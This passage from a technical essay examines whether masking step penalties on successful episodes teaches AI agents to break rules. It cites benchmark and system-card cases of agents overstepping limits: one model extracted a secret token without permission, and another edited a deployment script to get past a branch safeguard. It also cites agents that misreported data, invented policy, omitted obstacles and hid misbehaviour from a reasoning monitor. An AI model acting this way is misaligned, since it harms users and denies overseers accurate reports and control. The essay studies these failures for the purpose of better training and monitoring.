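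This removes the incentive to pass by any means, but also any reason to behave well afterwards. If the reward is fixed at zero, the agent gets the same reward whether it restores the file or deletes another. If each remaining step has a negative reward, the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can.

Lamb and colleagues compared several such rules on language-model agents. The violation was overspending a budget, which harms no one, but the arithmetic is the same. The table gives each rule's average shortfall from the best method, measured by the share of tasks solved within budget:

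| Response to overspending | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Stop the episode at the limit | 7.56 points |
| Let it continue, but give zero reward | 3.33 points |
| Let it continue, but give −1 whatever the outcome | 6.00 points |
| Charge a learned price for overspending | 7.46 points |
| Charge a learned price plus a penalty for the amount | 2.92 points |

Stopping the episode did worse than letting it continue for no reward, probably because the model never trained on the steps that broke the limit. The reward of −1 generally produced the best compliance, but the model completed fewer tasks. This reward ranks a failure within budget above a success that overspends, which is the right order if the violation is serious. The good result for zero reward shows that treating every violation as a failure doesn't always spoil training, though it seems to have done so in the driving test.

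These agents could see their remaining budget at every turn, and the program could measure overspending exactly. An unauthorised deletion is harder to detect. To end the episode at step 7, the program would have to identify the deletion as it happened, and a false alarm over a temporary file the agent had created would discard a good attempt.

### When a shortcut only sometimes does harm

Counting harmful episodes as failures may still not be enough to teach an agent to avoid a shortcut that is usually harmless. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,295 office and system tasks in which acting directly is usually safe, but a hidden hazard sometimes makes it catastrophic. The agent can check for the hazard first, though checking has a small drawback. A catastrophe replaces the whole reward with a negative one, however much of the task the agent completes, so success never cancels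 the penalty.

The hazard was present in about 12% of episodes. The table gives the share of those episodes in which the agent did harm:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, negative rewards × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| GRPO with a limit on harm | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
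| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

GRPO made all three models less safe, but the reward favoured the less safe choice, which was to act directly. Dong and colleagues kept only tasks in which acting directly had the higher expected reward, by 0.03 to 0.30. Multiplying the negative rewards by 8 should have reversed this on a typical task, because at the median risk of 8% and the median penalty of 0.7, it lowers the expected reward for acting directly by up to 0.39.

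Normalisation explains why the larger penalty had so little effect. In a group of 32 attempts with one catastrophe, the harmful attempt's advantage can't fall below about −5.6, however large the penalty. In groups without a catastrophe, the attempts that checked first still score below those that didn't. The limit on harm also had little effect, perhaps because the multiplier had too little time to rise in 40 training steps.

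TAP replaces GRPO's advantage with one that gives far more weight to the lowest-scoring attempts in a group. It reduced harm in all three models, and they still completed at least 94% of the tasks without a hazard. But the harm rates remained high, and the method works only if harmful attempts score lowest. With masking on success, TAP would fail in the ten-step example because the attempt with the deletion would score the same as a clean success.

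A rule that penalised acting without a check would apply every time the agent took the risk, including the many times nothing went wrong. In the ten-step example, the program would penalise deleting any file before confirming permission, whether or not anyone needed the file. Such a rule needs no estimate of the damage, but someone has to know in advance which checks matter.

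## How often success hides harmful steps

The practical effect of masking depends on how often agents break rules in tasks they complete. If they rarely do, masking removes few penalties for harmful steps.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term *corrupt success* for an episode in which the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks a required procedure on the way. They tested customer-service agents and found that, depending on the model, 27% to 78% of successes involved at least one violation that the success check didn't detect.

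The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer and has to follow a written policy. Retail customers want to cancel, change or return orders, and airline customers want to book, change or cancel flights. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four attempts at each task and accepted the benchmark's own verdict on success. They then rated each attempt on four axes:

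- *Utility* is whether the agent completed the task.
- *Efficiency* covers time, length, and redundant or irrelevant tool calls.
- *Interaction quality* is how well the agent served the customer.
- *Procedural integrity* is whether the agent followed the policy and told the truth.

Six of the ratings, all from the last two axes, also serve as gates, each scored 1 or 0:

- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions follow the policy.
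- *Policy faithfulness*: the agent describes the policy correctly.
- *Execution consistency*: the agent does what it claims to do.
- *Data faithfulness*: the agent reports prices, dates and other data as the tools returned them.
- *Intent adherence*: the agent respects the customer's stated wishes.
- *Question fulfilment*: the agent answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Gated success is the ordinary success score, 1 or 0, multiplied by all six gates, so a single violation reduces it to zero. Efficiency isn't a gate, so a mistyped command or an empty search would not make a success corrupt. The measure therefore leaves out most of the errors that supporters of masking want to forgive.

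| Model and tasks | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | All four attempts succeed | All four succeed, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

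The gates also change the ranking. Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi, but Kimi completed more of them without a violation.

### What the agents did wrong

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks. The table shows how many cases had each type of violation, and one case can have several types.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt successes flagged | 32 | 36 | 63 |
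| Confirmed by hand | 30 | 34 | 60 |
| Policy compliance | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Policy faithfulness | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Data faithfulness | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Execution consistency | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Intent or questions | 4 | 1 | 6 |

GPT-5's violations were the most varied. It offered compensation the policy didn't allow, and sometimes failed to take an action after getting the customer's agreement. In one case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed a regular membership, but still described her as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human. The attempt passed because GPT-5 had looked up the record and left the database unchanged.

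Kimi's mistakes were mostly about policy, such as inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation. It also told one customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m., although the booking was correct. Mistral often made up data or miscalculated. It quoted one customer a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542, and charged another $209 after they agreed to $69.

### How much depends on the gates and the judge

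The rate would be much lower if only policy compliance violations counted. These appear in 50 of the 131 cases, and in about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi's and 28% of Mistral's. They most closely resemble the unauthorised deletion in the ten-step example, and a program that checks actions against fixed rules could detect many of them. Most of the other violations are false or missing statements. These can also do harm, since the customer with the 11 p.m. flight could have arrived at the airport six hours too early. But the gates treat a small misstatement and an unauthorised charge alike, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation.

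The rate also depends on the judge. GPT-5 judged all three models, including itself. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen flags and 124 of the 131 airline cases, so few of the flags were false alarms. But they reread only flagged cases, so these checks don't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. If it missed a larger share of its own violations than of the other models', its low rate would be partly an artefact.

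Cao and colleagues also ran an automatic check on flags about unnecessary or disallowed actions. In about 90% of these cases, it found actions that were not on the task's list of expected actions. That list can leave out legitimate actions, so this is weaker confirmation than the 90% figure suggests.

In one of their own cases, a customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking, which the policy did allow, and the customer accepted. The simulator then wrongly ended the conversation before GPT-5 could make the booking. The benchmark treated any change to the database as a failure, so the attempt counted as a success only because the conversation ended early.

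Earlier in the same conversation, GPT-5 had transferred the customer to a human after she had refused a transfer. The episode succeeded because the simulator stopped before the agent made the booking, so masking on success would cancel a penalty for that transfer. If the agent had made the booking, the episode would have failed and the penalty would have remained, even though the transfer was the same.

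### Newer measurements

Several benchmarks from 2026 separate completing a task from completing it safely. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, has the most data, with 84,600 attempts. Eleven were unresolved, and the rest divide as follows:

| | Met the safety criteria | Broke a safety criterion | Share that broke one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36,301 | 4,560 | 11.2% |
| Incorrect | 33,858 | 9,870 | 22.6% |

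Incorrect attempts were about twice as likely to break a safety criterion as correct ones. Some of that gap may come from agents that produced nothing, since *ShellBench* marks 940 attempts as failing every criterion on their task, probably because there was no work to grade. Without those attempts, the share of incorrect attempts that broke a safety criterion would fall only to about 21%. Masking penalties on success would cancel them in nearly a third of the attempts that broke a safety criterion.

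*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found fewer violations. Agents attempted each of its 165 tasks with forbidden actions or protected data 16 times, for a total of 2,640 attempts. They avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of attempts but met all the requirements in only 66.8%, so most failures were incomplete work. The other 8.8%, or 232 attempts, included a violation, and it is unclear how many of those otherwise completed the task. Even if all of them did, only 11.6% of completed attempts would include a violation.

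The rate is higher when researchers build the hazard into the task. *OSGuard* (2026) added risks to computer tasks that its agent could already complete. The agent reached the goal in all 45 runs, but did so unsafely in 17 of them (37.8%). It did worst on tasks where it could destroy data by overwriting or deleting it. A guardrail that checked the agent's actions reduced unsafe completions to 15 and stopped two runs before they finished, one of which had been a safe success without the guardrail. Because the risks were added deliberately, these figures don't measure how often ordinary tasks contain them.

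*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes each office task authorises and counts any others as side effects. Several models completed most of the tasks but differed sharply in how often they made unauthorised changes. Side effects were about twice as common when a task's parts depended on each other or involved several tools.

A per-attempt rate can also understate the risk to someone who uses an agent repeatedly. *BARC-Bench* (2026) therefore gives each agent five attempts at an ordinary request and reports how often all five are free of violations. If an agent is safe in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, all five will be safe only about 59% of the time.

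### What developers' system cards count

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also include counts of improper actions. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) tested models in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, where every task could be completed safely. The "policy" in the table is a set of instructions, given to the deployed agent by default, on when to ask the user for approval.

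| Misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some types have a higher rate than the total, presumably because OpenAI measured each type only on tasks where it could happen. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these outcomes occurred in completed tasks, so the table doesn't give a rate of corrupt success.

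OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with each model writing a new final turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times (0.063% of tasks) for GPT-6 Astra. It gave GPT-6 Astra a milder flag in 13.62% of tasks, more than 200 times as often, so the rate depends heavily on how serious a violation must be to count.

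Some of the serious cases show how a violation can help complete a task. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it extracted a running service's secret token without asking and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, a safeguard allowed deployment only from a project's main branch, so GPT-6 Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception. Testing whether the notifications or the deployment worked wouldn't detect either violation.

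The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so some of the apparent improvement could come from missed violations. GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for the comparison model. That doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because serious flags were still about 57% less common in tasks where neither model showed such signs.

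Newer models don't always behave better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that these two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduce these omissions.

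A total count of improper actions would miss that change, as would a final check of the work that ignores the agent's report of it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) is also sceptical of the models' similar scores on most other alignment tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse.

### Does masking cause these violations?

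There is good evidence that harmful steps occur in successful episodes. Cao and colleagues, *ShellBench* and *OSGuard* all found them, with different agents and tasks.

The evidence that outcome-only training leaves harmful steps in place is narrower. Li and Shi's models broke the rules in nearly every episode after such training, but they were small models in simulated tasks. The benchmarks add little because they test finished models and don't compare training methods.

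No study has shown that masking on success causes more violations. The argument that it does comes from the incentive derived in the previous section. Attributing Kimi's or Mistral's corrupt successes to masking would require knowing that their developers used it and comparing each model with the same model trained without it.

No leading laboratory appears to disclose how it treats penalties for individual steps when an episode succeeds. OpenAI comes closest, writing that its training "does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions when they arise across other tasks". This might mean the penalties apply whatever the outcome, but OpenAI doesn't say so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't give the reward rule. It also mentions changes to the data used before reinforcement learning, so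 the effect of the penalties can't be isolated from the lower rates of improper action.

### How masking can hide violations from the training log

Developers usually follow a training run by plotting its rewards. If the program records only the masked reward, violations in successful episodes don't show up in those plots.

Suppose a training program runs 1,000 episodes at a time. The agent breaks a rule in 30% of them, at the same rate in successes and failures, and each violation has a penalty of 0.5. The table compares an early stage of training with two possible later stages.

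| | Early | Later, same violation rate | Later, double the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeed | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Episodes with a violation | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Violations still penalised after masking | 150 | 15 | 30 |
| Average penalty before masking | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Average penalty after masking | 0.075 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |

The recorded penalty falls by 90% even though the agent breaks the rule as often as before. If violations double, the recorded penalty still falls by 80%. Someone who saw only the masked penalties would probably think the agent was learning to follow the rule.

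To avoid this, the program should count penalties before it applies the mask, and split the counts by outcome and by type. For the ten-step example, it would record a success with one tool error, one empty search and one unauthorised deletion, alongside the masked reward of 1. The developers could then plot the share of successful episodes that include a deletion. A share is more useful than a raw count, which would rise if the agent succeeded more often.

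Splitting penalties by type matters because a drop in common, minor errors can lower the total even when rare, serious errors increase. If tool errors fall from 500 to 200 while unauthorised deletions rise from 5 to 20, total penalties fall from 505 to 220.

Recording the counts is easy if the program cancels penalties after the final check, because it has already calculated them. But if the reward formula applies penalties only in failed episodes, as DRIM's does, the system would also have to run its detector or judge on successful episodes, even though the results wouldn't affect the reward. If the judge is a large model, checking a random sample of successes would reduce the extra computation.

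Even unmasked penalty counts include only what the program can detect, so developers would also need people or a separate judge to read some successful episodes in full, including episodes with no recorded penalties.
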